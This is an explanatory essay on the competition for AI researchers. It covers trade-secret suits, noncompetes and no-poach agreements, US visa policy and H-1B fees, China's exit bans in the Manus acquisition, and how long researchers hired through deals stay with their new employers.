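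In February 2026 Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Brittain's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). The amended complaint centred on Li, according to Konduparty (2026). Lin dismissed it in June and did not let xAI amend it again. She reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

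Lin decided only that xAI had not alleged enough against OpenAI, so her ruling doesn't establish whether any employee took secrets. It shows how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible. The old employer has to show that the new employer improperly acquired or used the secret, but the new employer trains its models in private. If a competitor's next model improves, an outsider can't easily tell whether the competitor used a stolen data mixture or found a better one.

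A trade-secret claim can still be expensive for a buyer when there is clear evidence that files were taken. Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, accused its former engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before founding a company that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but he received a presidential pardon.

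### Taking colleagues along

Researchers who have worked together often want to leave together, as three did when they moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Meta. Many employers therefore ask staff to promise not to recruit former colleagues for a time after leaving. English courts may enforce such a promise if it is reasonable, particularly against a senior manager who tries to take a team. A California appeals court refused to enforce one in *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare Services* (2018), and employers in the state can no longer rely on them.

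Even where the promise is binding, it usually covers only the person who made it. If a former team leader says nothing and her colleagues apply to her new company on their own, she has probably not recruited them. It is difficult to prove that she privately encouraged them. An employee who organises a mass departure before resigning takes a greater legal risk, because she still owes her employer loyalty, even in California.

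### When employers agree not to compete

Some Californian companies also agreed not to recruit each other's employees, to keep them from moving. Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and others made these no-poach agreements from about 2005. The employees had not consented to the agreements and mostly did not know about them.

Court documents show how the companies enforced their no-poaching agreements. When Google tried to hire members of Apple's browser team in 2005, Steve Jobs reportedly told Google co-founder Sergey Brin, "if you hire a single one of these people that means war." In 2007 Jobs complained that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, passed on the complaint, and Google dismissed the recruiter. Jobs replied to the news with a smiley face.

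In 2010 the Department of Justice sued six companies, which settled by promising to stop and paid no fine. Employees then brought a class action for more than 64,000 technical staff. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe offered $324.5 million, but in 2014 Judge Lucy Koh rejected this as too low. She approved $415 million the following year. That was about $6,500 per employee before legal fees, and roughly a seventh of the $3 billion in pay that the employees' expert estimated they had lost.

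The agreements were also fragile, because any large company that refused to join could recruit freely. Facebook refused and hired many people from Google. In late 2010 Google gave all its staff a raise of at least 10%, which the employees' lawyers presented as a response to Facebook's recruiting.

Since 2016, US authorities have treated a plain agreement between companies not to recruit each other's staff as a possible crime, though a narrow promise needed for a genuine joint project can still be lawful. European authorities have also become stricter. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included a no-poach agreement. AI developers would therefore take a large legal risk if they tried to end the pay war by agreeing not to recruit each other's researchers.

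### Do noncompetes reduce job moves?

Michigan provides a better test than a simple comparison of California with other states, which can't settle the question because California differs from them in many other ways. In 1985 Michigan's legislature passed a new competition law and, apparently without noticing, repealed the old statute that made noncompetes unenforceable.

In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming studied how often inventors changed employers after Michigan began enforcing noncompetes. They tracked inventors through patents, which usually name both the inventor and the employer. They compared the change in Michigan with that in states that still did not enforce noncompetes, and allowed for the troubles of Michigan's car industry. Relative to inventors in those states, Michigan inventors became about 8%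 less likely to change employers. The effect was roughly twice as large for inventors in narrow technical fields.

The result for specialists is worrying for AI researchers, whose skills are also valuable to only a few employers. But an 8% fall means that for every 100 inventors who would have moved under the old law, about 92 still moved under the new one. Noncompetes therefore prevented far fewer moves than their wording suggests. The method misses anyone who changed jobs and never patented again.

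In *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming found that Michigan's change drove some inventors, especially the most productive, to states that did not enforce noncompetes. British founders make a similar argument about losing researchers to California.

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used the monthly US household survey from 1994 to 2001 to compare how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers in the country's main technology clusters. Those in Silicon Valley were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to change employers in any month, a rate roughly 40% higher than average. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed employers almost as often, so Silicon Valley's own culture can't be the whole explanation. But Californians in other industries changed jobs no more often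 than people elsewhere, so a ban on noncompetes seems to allow job-hopping without necessarily causing it.

### The argument about innovation

Employers argue they invest less in people who can leave at any time. Mark Callaghan of the law firm Littler told Ward-Brennan that many City employers consider noncompetes essential to stop key staff from leaving quickly with relationships, knowledge and business strategy. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study that linked a move from no enforcement of noncompetes to an average level with 14% more training. In the UK, the CMA found only slightly more formal training among workers with noncompetes.

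The argument could be stronger for frontier AI than for most work. A developer that lets a newcomer help run a huge cluster pays for costly training, and a competitor that hires the newcomer a year later gets the benefit free. If employers could not restrict departures, they might also share less information internally, so researchers would learn less from each other.

Newcomers answer that a new company can hire experienced people only if their current employers let them leave. Graduates can't replace researchers who have already trained a large model, so a year's delay at every established developer could stop a startup from assembling a team. The delay also makes it harder for researchers who stay to use another offer as leverage. The Department for Business and Trade cites research finding that stricter enforcement of non-compete clauses cut earnings by as much as 4%.

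One of the broadest studies of innovation supports the newcomers. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei examined every change in US state noncompete law between 1991 and 2014. When a state made noncompetes easier to enforce by a typical amount, its patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 16–19% over the following ten years. Publicly traded companies invested more in research, as employers predict, but produced less innovation. This fits the idea that know-how leads to more innovation when people carry it between companies.

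Patents are a poor measure for AI developers, which keep many of their best methods secret. The state laws also covered whole economies, and a few hundred people running giant training jobs may not respond like the average inventor. More direct evidence comes from California, where the lack of noncompetes has not stopped OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta from spending enormous sums on research. But these companies, unlike ordinary employers, can retain people with unvested shares worth millions.

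Smaller companies can't always do that. One option in the British working paper would allow companies with fewer than 250 employees to use noncompetes of up to six months, and larger companies up to three. DeepMind could then delay a researcher leaving for a startup only half as long as the startup could delay one leaving for DeepMind. A large company that wanted a startup's team immediately would also have to pay the startup to release them.

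## What happens when governments restrict where AI researchers can work?

A government can prevent a researcher's move altogether by refusing them entry or forbidding them to leave, while an employer's contract can delay it by a year or two. The United States mainly limits entry. China has used exit bans, most visibly against two founders of the AI startup Manus after Meta bought it.

Limits on entry could seriously hurt American developers because so many of their researchers came from abroad. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded in the US, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). A leaked list suggested that half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Washington Post* article by Damien Ma.

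### How a foreign researcher gets to work in the United States

A typical foreign researcher comes to the US on an F-1 student visa to do a doctorate. After graduating, she can work there for a year, or three if her degree is in science or technology. During that time her employer usually applies for an H-1B, a three-year visa for skilled workers that the employer can normally renew once. Companies can get 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with an advanced degree from a US university. They request far more, so the government holds a lottery. Universities and nonprofit research institutes are exempt from the limit.

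The O-1A visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no lottery and no annual limit. An applicant who hasn't won a major international prize has to meet at least three of eight criteria, which include publishing scholarly articles, judging other people's work and earning a high salary. A researcher who has published well-known papers, reviews for conferences and earns a million dollars a year has a good chance of qualifying. The people to whom Meta offered $100 million therefore rarely depended on the H-1B lottery. The lottery matters more for researchers at the start of their careers, who don't have such a record yet.

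A green card gives its holder permanent residence and the freedom to change jobs or found a company. The US issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for family members, and normally gives no more than 7% to people born in any one country. Indian applicants can wait more than a decade and Chinese applicants several years. In the meantime, most of them need an employer to sponsor their visa. They can move to another large company willing to take over the paperwork, but leaving to start their own company is much riskier. The wait therefore helps employers keep them.

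The table shows the main limits on these routes.

| Limit | Whom it affects | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B fee | New H-1B workers recruited from abroad | Extended for a year in September, despite court rulings against it; appeals pending |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Everyone who needs a place under the annual limit | Proposed in August |
| Wage-weighted lottery | H-1B applicants at companies | In force since February |
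| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain institutional ties | In force since 2020 |
| Export rules on sharing technology | Foreign nationals without a green card | In force |

### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025, President Donald Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker. They had previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000. The order generally exempted ordinary renewals and foreigners already in the US on student visas (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). OpenAI could therefore hire a Chinese student from Stanford without paying the fee, but would have to pay it for an engineer living in Toronto.

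A frontier developer could easily afford the fee. At Anthropic, it would equal about a month's wages for a job that might last years. At a university, it could exceed a postdoctoral researcher's annual salary. It would also burden a startup with little cash, which could not pay the government in shares as it pays its staff.

The Trump administration justified the fee as a way to stop companies from hiring cheaper foreigners instead of Americans. Opponents argued that Trump had no power to charge it. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports that Judge Leo Sorokin ruled in June 2026 for 20 states that had sued. He found that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised. Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, reports that an appeals court in Boston refused in July to suspend Sorokin's order while it considered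 the case.

A judge in Washington, DC, had upheld the fee in December 2025, and the US Chamber of Commerce appealed. A California judge later set aside the policies that put the fee into effect because the agencies had not followed the required procedure (Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). The government could correct that mistake by following the procedure, but this would not resolve Sorokin's objection, because an agency can't give the president the power to tax. Trump nevertheless extended his order for another year in September 2026.

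The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried a different legal route. In August, its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a permanent fee of $103,265 to recover part of what several government departments spend on the immigration system. Congress has authorised DHS to charge fees that recover such costs, so the proposal may be easier to defend as a fee than Trump's order was. But it would raise $8.8 billion a year if companies paid it for all 85,000 places, and a court may doubt that so large a sum should be charged for so few people.

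The proposed fee would cost AI companies more than the original one. It covers every petition that counts towards the annual limit, with no exception for graduates of American universities, so OpenAI would pay the same fee for the Chinese student from Stanford as for the engineer from Toronto. Universities would pay less than under Trump's order, because their petitions don't count towards the limit.

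### A lottery that favours high pay

A second change helps frontier developers. Since 27 February 2026, the H-1B lottery has given better odds to people with higher wages. The government sorts job offers into four levels by comparing the wage with the usual pay for that occupation and area. Applicants at the lowest level get one entry, and those at the highest get four.

Before the change, DHS projected how it would affect the odds. The last column below shows a graduate's chance of winning at least once if their employer enters them in the lottery three times and the odds stay the same.

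| Wage level | Chance in one year | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Old lottery, any level | 30% | 65% |
| New lottery, level 1 | 15% | 39% |
| New lottery, level 2 | 31% | 67% |
| New lottery, level 3 | 46% | 84% |
| New lottery, level 4 | 61% | 94% |

Almost any researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns enough for the top wage level. A startup that offers a modest salary and many shares is at a disadvantage, because only the wage counts. The rule therefore makes it slightly harder for startups to compete with the richest companies for foreign graduates.

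### Limits on Chinese researchers

The broadest US security limit on Chinese students is Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed in May 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers who have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that supports the Chinese government's "military-civil fusion" strategy of putting civilian technology to military use. It doesn't apply to undergraduates. The State Department has never published a full list of the institutions, so students may not know that a degree from a particular university will get their visa refused.

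In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year, about a sixth to a quarter of those starting science and technology courses. President Joe Biden left it in place. In his November 2026 *Washington Post* article, Ma urged the US to repeal it.

Export rules can restrict a researcher who is already in the country. The US treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country, even if it happens inside the US. A company may therefore need a license before a Chinese engineer can work on projects such as the design of some advanced chips. Green-card holders are exempt.

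Policy has also been hard to predict. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the US would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Within three months, Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 of them. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes similar uncertainty from 2018 onwards, when visa renewal delays left some students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. A student choosing where to do a five- or six-year doctorate has reason to avoid that risk, even if she would probably get the visa.

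### What other countries offer

Other governments have tried to attract people US policy discourages. In 2025, the European Union announced €500 million to draw researchers, and Canada promised a faster immigration route for H-1B visa holders. The UK's Global Talent visa lets a recognised researcher move without a job offer. In 2025, a five-year visa cost about £6,000, much of it an upfront health charge. A researcher who uses it to join DeepMind may face a long noncompete.

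China introduced its K visa in October 2025, days after Trump's order. Young foreign graduates in science and technology can apply for it without an employer or an invitation, so they don't depend on a company, which is the main drawback of the H-1B. But moving to China has other drawbacks, such as the language and little prospect of permanent residence. Many young Chinese people, who face high unemployment, objected to inviting competitors.

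China has struggled to attract foreign AI researchers despite offering special visas, research grants and other incentives, according to a study reported in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). China has done much better at keeping the researchers it educates.

### Is the United States losing its AI researchers?

Three recent studies seem to give different answers, mainly because they measure different things.

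| Source | People counted | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI authors and inventors outside China | Arrivals in the US minus departures | Down 89% since 2017 |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at US institutions in 2019 | Where they worked six years later | 87 still at US institutions |
| Carnegie Endowment | More than 10,000 authors at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 | Where they worked | 41% in China, 34% in the US |

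Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows a sharp fall in net migration of AI researchers and developers to the US, meaning arrivals minus departures. The twelve-month average fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The report's summary says that the number moving to the US has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year, but the data behind that statement are the net figures, not arrivals.

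Net migration can fall sharply even when arrivals fall only slightly. If 1,000 researchers arrive one year and 700 leave, the net gain is 300. If 850 arrive the next year and 820 leave, the net gain is 30, a drop of 90%, although arrivals fell by only 15%. The figures show that the US was gaining far fewer researchers from migration than before, but the number arriving may have fallen by much less than the net gain.

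Stanford HAI also counted about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in the US in 2025, more than in any other country in its data, which leave out China. Such counts vary widely with the definition. 凤凰网, citing the research-data company Digital Science, reports only 14,000 active AI researchers in the US, compared with 51,000 in China.

Sheehan and Zhuang looked only at people who had already moved to the US. They took a random sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors, found 100 with first degrees from China who were studying or working at US institutions, and checked where they were in 2025. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three to institutions in other countries. Sheehan called it "honestly quite surprising" how well the US had kept them, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The sample is small, so the true share who stayed could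 be from about 79% to 92%, but 13 departures in six years is only a little over 2% a year.

In the third study, the Carnegie Endowment counted NeurIPS authors and found that China overtook the US between 2022 and 2025. China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6% and the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

The US share can fall by a quarter without the country losing anyone, because the conference accepted roughly twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors doubled too, then for every 46 authors working in the US in 2022 there were about 68 in 2025, while the number in China rose from 27 to 81.

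Carnegie's figures also show where China's gain came from. In 2022, about 46% of the authors had a first degree from China, and 57% of those worked there, which comes to 26% of all authors. In 2025, the figures were 57% and 69%, or 39% of all authors. If only 57% had stayed in 2025, that total would have been about 32%. So nearly half of the increase came from China educating a larger share of the authors, and the rest came from a larger share of them staying. People educated elsewhere can account for only about one percentage point of China's 2025 total.

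By another Carnegie measure, the US gained 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China lost 1,729. These figures are close to the number of people in the sample who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there. They therefore include moves from earlier years, so someone who moved to Boston in 2005 still counts as an American gain.

The studies are consistent with each other when researchers already settled in the US are considered separately from new arrivals. If a country has 1,000 foreign researchers, and 23 leave and 100 arrive each year, the number grows by 77 a year. If arrivals then fall to 23, growth stops, even though almost all the researchers who were already there have stayed. Something similar seems to be happening in the US, which has kept most of its Chinese researchers but attracts a smaller share of the next generation. Many conference authors are doctoral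 students, so a change in where students go appears quickly in the Carnegie data.

The recent H-1B changes cannot explain this shift, because researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers in May 2025, four months before Trump announced the fee. The share of authors with Chinese first degrees who worked or studied at Chinese institutions had already risen from 37% in 2019 to 57% in 2022. The pandemic, which closed borders, and Proclamation 10043 both came between those years.

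Carnegie suggests two likely causes: graduates can find good jobs in China's AI industry more easily, and tighter visa rules make it harder to leave. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma also described the change as both a push and a pull, and called China's AI industry "formidable". The study can't separate the two causes. If the pull of jobs in China is strong enough, repealing every visa restriction would bring back only some of the missing students.

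### What did earlier limits on migration do?

Earlier changes to migration policy provide better evidence of cause and effect. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024), Britta Glennon studied the fall in the annual H-1B limit from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. She compared multinational companies that had relied heavily on the visa with similar companies that had not, and also examined later years when a visa lottery determined which companies could hire.

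Glennon found that the companies responded by hiring abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. For every 100 visas they failed to get, they added about 40 employees at their foreign offices, and the most international companies added about 90. The same thing may be happening now. Pavithran reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has moved to expand in India as businesses adjust to the new rules.

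A frontier developer loses less from this than the country does, because an engineer in Toronto can run experiments on a cluster in Texas. But a newcomer in Toronto has fewer experienced colleagues nearby to learn from, and a startup may have no foreign office.

Other research suggests that the average H-1B worker has little effect on innovation. In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022), Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared companies that won H-1B workers in the 2006 and 2007 lotteries with companies that lost. The winners did not produce significantly more patents, and the new workers largely replaced others whom the companies would otherwise have employed. This is a strong test because the winners were chosen by chance. However, it covers all kinds of skilled workers, so it is weak evidence about the few hundred people who can run a frontier training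 job.

The best evidence on exceptional scientists comes from Nazi Germany, which began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied chemists who moved to the US. American chemistry was growing anyway, so to isolate the émigrés' effect they compared patents by US inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists, who had stayed in Germany.

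Patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow, so the economists also used the fields of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed, wherever they went, and still found a large effect. Most of the gain came from people new to these fields, and established American inventors did not become much more productive.

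*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared German university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later.

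The comparison with AI is imperfect because the émigrés were professors who taught students and published their work, while a researcher at OpenAI may be unable to tell anyone outside the company what she has learned. Universities in the 1930s also did not depend on equipment costing billions. But how the gain came about is relevant to visa policy, because it suggests that much of an outstanding scientist's value to a country comes from the people she trains. Her employer receives only part of that value, so even a company that pays her very well may do less to bring her in than would be best for the country.

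### Does keeping people out make a country safer?

Governments have reason to worry about who works on advanced AI. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked for Google, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. Researchers can also legally take tacit knowledge home. Yang Zhilin completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot, whose Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download.

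Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers give a rough idea of what would have happened if the US had refused everyone to prevent such cases. It would have kept ten people from taking American experience back to China, but lost the 87 who stayed, of whom 41 now work for US companies and 40 are professors at US universities. Most of the 100 would probably have worked in China instead, so Chinese institutions would have gained many more researchers than the ten they got.

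This calculation counts everyone equally, which understates the security argument. The ten who returned were unusually influential, including two startup founders and two leaders at large technology companies. They might also have achieved less without an American education. But China depends less on American education than it once did. In a 2025 study of DeepSeek's researchers, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

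A narrow restriction, such as refusing a person who has worked on military projects or limiting access to particular files, is easier to justify than a broad one because it addresses an identifiable risk. Proclamation 10043 is less precise, since it can exclude students because of the university they attended, whatever they studied there. The H-1B fee isn't a security measure. It is the same for a Canadian as for a graduate of a Chinese military academy, and a foreign government that wanted to place a spy in an AI company would be willing to pay it.

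Suspicion can itself drive researchers away. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of Chinese university researchers in the US felt that the government had racially profiled them. A historical example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, the US withdrew his security clearance because it suspected he was a communist. When he tried to leave, it kept him in the country for five years, partly hoping that his knowledge would go out of date. He then moved to China and led its missile programme.

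### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as compiling a research report or building a website. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, developed the product in China and launched it in March 2025. The agent relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so its value was mostly in the software around those models and in the people who wrote that software.

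Being based in China soon became a disadvantage for Butterfly Effect. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models there, and US rules restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. The company raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, then moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025. It reportedly dismissed most of its roughly 120 employees in China and took about 40 key engineers with it.

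On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Manus had about 100 employees and had passed $100 million in annual revenue. Meta bought the whole company instead of hiring the team and paying for a license, and promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

China's Ministry of Commerce announced on 8 January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with the country's laws on technology exports and overseas investment. In March, officials called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. They then told the two men not to leave China, as the *Financial Times* first reported. Xiao and Ji could still travel within the country.

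On 27 April, China's National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to unwind it. Meta said the deal had complied with the law. The commission applied Chinese foreign investment rules to a company headquartered in Singapore, on the grounds that the technology and the people had come from China.

Beijing ordered the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus four months after the deal was announced. By then, about 100 Manus employees had reportedly moved into Meta's offices in Singapore. Meta can return the shares, and the former owners can return the money if they still have it and are willing to, but neither company can undo what the engineers have learned from each other. Beijing also can't make an employee in Singapore work for a new owner. She can resign and apply for a job at Meta, though visiting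 China afterwards would be risky.

China had two ways to put pressure on the companies. It held the founders, which an American or European competition authority could not do to enforce a merger decision. It could also threaten Meta's income. Although the Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram, Meta earned about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, roughly nine times what it reportedly paid for Manus.

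### Other limits on leaving China

China began restricting its AI researchers' travel before the Manus case. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the US. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and describe their meetings when they returned. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the US might arrest an executive to gain leverage, as China believes happened when Canada detained Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in 2018.

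At about the same time, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been told not to travel abroad freely and that the company's owner was holding their passports. This resembles an exit ban, but it relies on employees' fear of losing their jobs, or of something worse, while officials enforce a formal ban at the border. Chinese law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they believe the departure could harm national security, and people sometimes learn that they are banned only when they reach the airport.

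An exit ban protects know-how more completely than a noncompete. It has no fixed time limit, covers every foreign employer and requires no compensation. It also stops a researcher from taking a whole team to a buyer abroad, which may be what the Chinese government feared most about Manus. If many startups had done what Manus did, China would have paid to educate engineers whose companies then belonged to Meta or Google.

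The main drawback is that a ban on a few people changes the plans of many others. Suppose a Chinese researcher in California believes that returning to found a company in Beijing would be worth $1 million more to her than staying. She also sees a 5% chance that the government will one day stop her from selling the company to a foreign buyer, which would lose her $50 million. The expected loss of $2.5 million is more than the $1 million gain, so she stays in California, and China loses her even if it never issues a ban.

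The Manus case may frighten founders more than the earlier travel limits did, because Xiao and Ji had already moved their company abroad. Other Chinese founders in Singapore or California now have reason to avoid visiting China, even for a family funeral. Investors also have to consider that a startup with Chinese founders might not be able to sell itself to an American company, so they will pay less for its shares.

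Nobody has yet measured whether these effects outweigh the number of people the bans keep in China. Most Chinese researchers never plan to emigrate or sell a company to Meta, and the growth of companies like Moonshot gives them good reasons to stay. The danger for China is greatest among its most ambitious founders. A founder who hopes to sell to a foreign buyer now has an incentive to leave before building anything officials would want to keep, and to hire the first engineers in Singapore. Young engineers in China would then lose the chance to learn from that team.

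## Did the captured researchers stay, and did the buyers gain ground?

A company that captures researchers wants to keep them and to gain ground on its rivals, but it can achieve one without the other. Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI brought Noam Shazeer back in August 2024, and Google made him co-lead of Gemini, its main series of models. On 17 June 2026, about 22 months later, he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. By then he had apparently helped Google catch up. *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026) describes him as a key figure in Gemini's progress in closing the gap with ChatGPT.

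Google's $2.7 billion payment works out to about $123 million for each month Shazeer stayed. If he had stayed four years, it would have been $56 million a month. Both figures overstate what Google paid for him, because the money also covered his colleagues and the license. Kahn presumes that Shazeer had already served any period the deal required.

Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving Google after nine years to join Anthropic. He had led the work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the hiring war. Google failed to keep Jumper, but it had not acquired him through a deal, so his departure does not count as a failed purchase.

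### Where the others went

The table tracks some of the best-known people whom companies hired through deals or personal offers. A minimum time means the person was still there on the last date shown and may have stayed much longer.

| Person | Hired by | What happened next | Time in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman (Inflection) | Microsoft, March 2024 | Formed a superintelligence team there in November 2025 | At least 20 months |
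| David Luan (Adept) | Amazon, June 2024 | Left in early 2026 | About 20 months |
| Pieter Abbeel (Covariant) | Amazon, August 2024 | Took charge of its frontier model research in December 2025 | At least 16 months |
| Noam Shazeer (Character.AI) | Google, August 2024 | Announced a move to OpenAI in June 2026 | About 22 months |
| Alexandr Wang (Scale AI) | Meta, June 2025 | Still ran its AI work in November 2026 | At least 17 months |
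| Varun Mohan (Windsurf) | Google, July 2025 | Launched a coding tool, Antigravity, in November 2025 | At least 4 months |
| Ruoming Pang (Apple) | Meta, July 2025 | Reportedly moved to OpenAI in early 2026 | About 7 months |
| Andrew Tulloch (Thinking Machines) | Meta, October 2025 | Leaving, according to a September 2026 report | About 11 months |
| Barret Zoph (Thinking Machines) | OpenAI, January 2026 | Left in June 2026 | About 5 months |
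| Luke Metz (Thinking Machines) | OpenAI, January 2026 | Moved to Meta in August 2026 | About 7 months |

Tulloch delayed leaving Meta until it had launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant, according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. If his reported offer of $1.5 billion had been accurate and had vested evenly over six years, he would have earned about $230 million in eleven months. But Meta disputed the figure, and the terms he eventually accepted are not public.

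Some of Meta's recruits left much sooner. Wired reported in August 2025 that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month. In late June 2026 Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, an AI safety startup, but it ended the arrangement about three months later. A Meta spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned." He blamed a clash of working styles, according to 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*, a report on a Korean news site. More pay would not have prevented departures like these, so they should be counted separately from those in which a rival makes a better offer.

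Thinking Machines Lab suffered most from this movement. Zoph and Metz had left OpenAI in 2024 to help Mira Murati found it, and both returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Zoph came back as head of enterprise sales, so OpenAI did not regain a full-time researcher. He left again within months. Metz later moved to Meta, where he reports to Wang, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). In July, Lilian Weng also left Thinking Machines, and 新智元 reports that OpenAI hired her to lead research on AI systems that improve themselves. By then, the startup had lost four co-founders in a year.

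### Why famous names are a poor guide

Journalists write about researchers who move and seldom report that one has stayed, so these cases are weak evidence that captured researchers rarely stay two years. Suppose companies hire 300 prominent researchers and 30 leave within a year. If newspapers cover 15 of the departures and mention five people who stayed, a reader who counts the names will think that three quarters of the recruits left, when nine tenths of them stayed.

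The table above has the same flaw. It over-represents founders and people with enormous pay packages, who are unusually free to leave. A founder who is already rich can give up unvested shares more easily than an engineer with a mortgage, and investors will readily fund the founder's next company. The many less famous engineers who moved with Shazeer or Suleyman may have behaved differently.

A fairer count would start with a list made before anyone knew who would leave, such as the eleven recruits Zuckerberg named in his June 2025 memo, and follow everyone on it. Eleven people are too few to establish a general rate, but the economist J. Daniel Kim followed hundreds of thousands of people from ordinary startups.

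### Do acquired employees leave sooner?

*Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) uses US Census records that link workers to their employers, and covers about 3,700 high-tech startups that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. It compares some 230,000 of the startups' employees with the same buyers' 1.6 million regular hires from the same year, and repeats the comparison for people of similar age, gender and previous pay.

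By the year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired employees had left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap then narrowed, perhaps because people who disliked their new employer found out quickly and those who remained were reasonably content. Over three years, the acquired employees were only about 15% more likely to have left.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their employer, while most acquired employees learn about the sale when it is announced. To test this, he treated a company as entrepreneurial if most of the people who had left it earlier joined startups. Acquired employees left more often when their startup was more entrepreneurial than the buyer. Ordinary hires who made a similar change did not, presumably because they had known what they were choosing.

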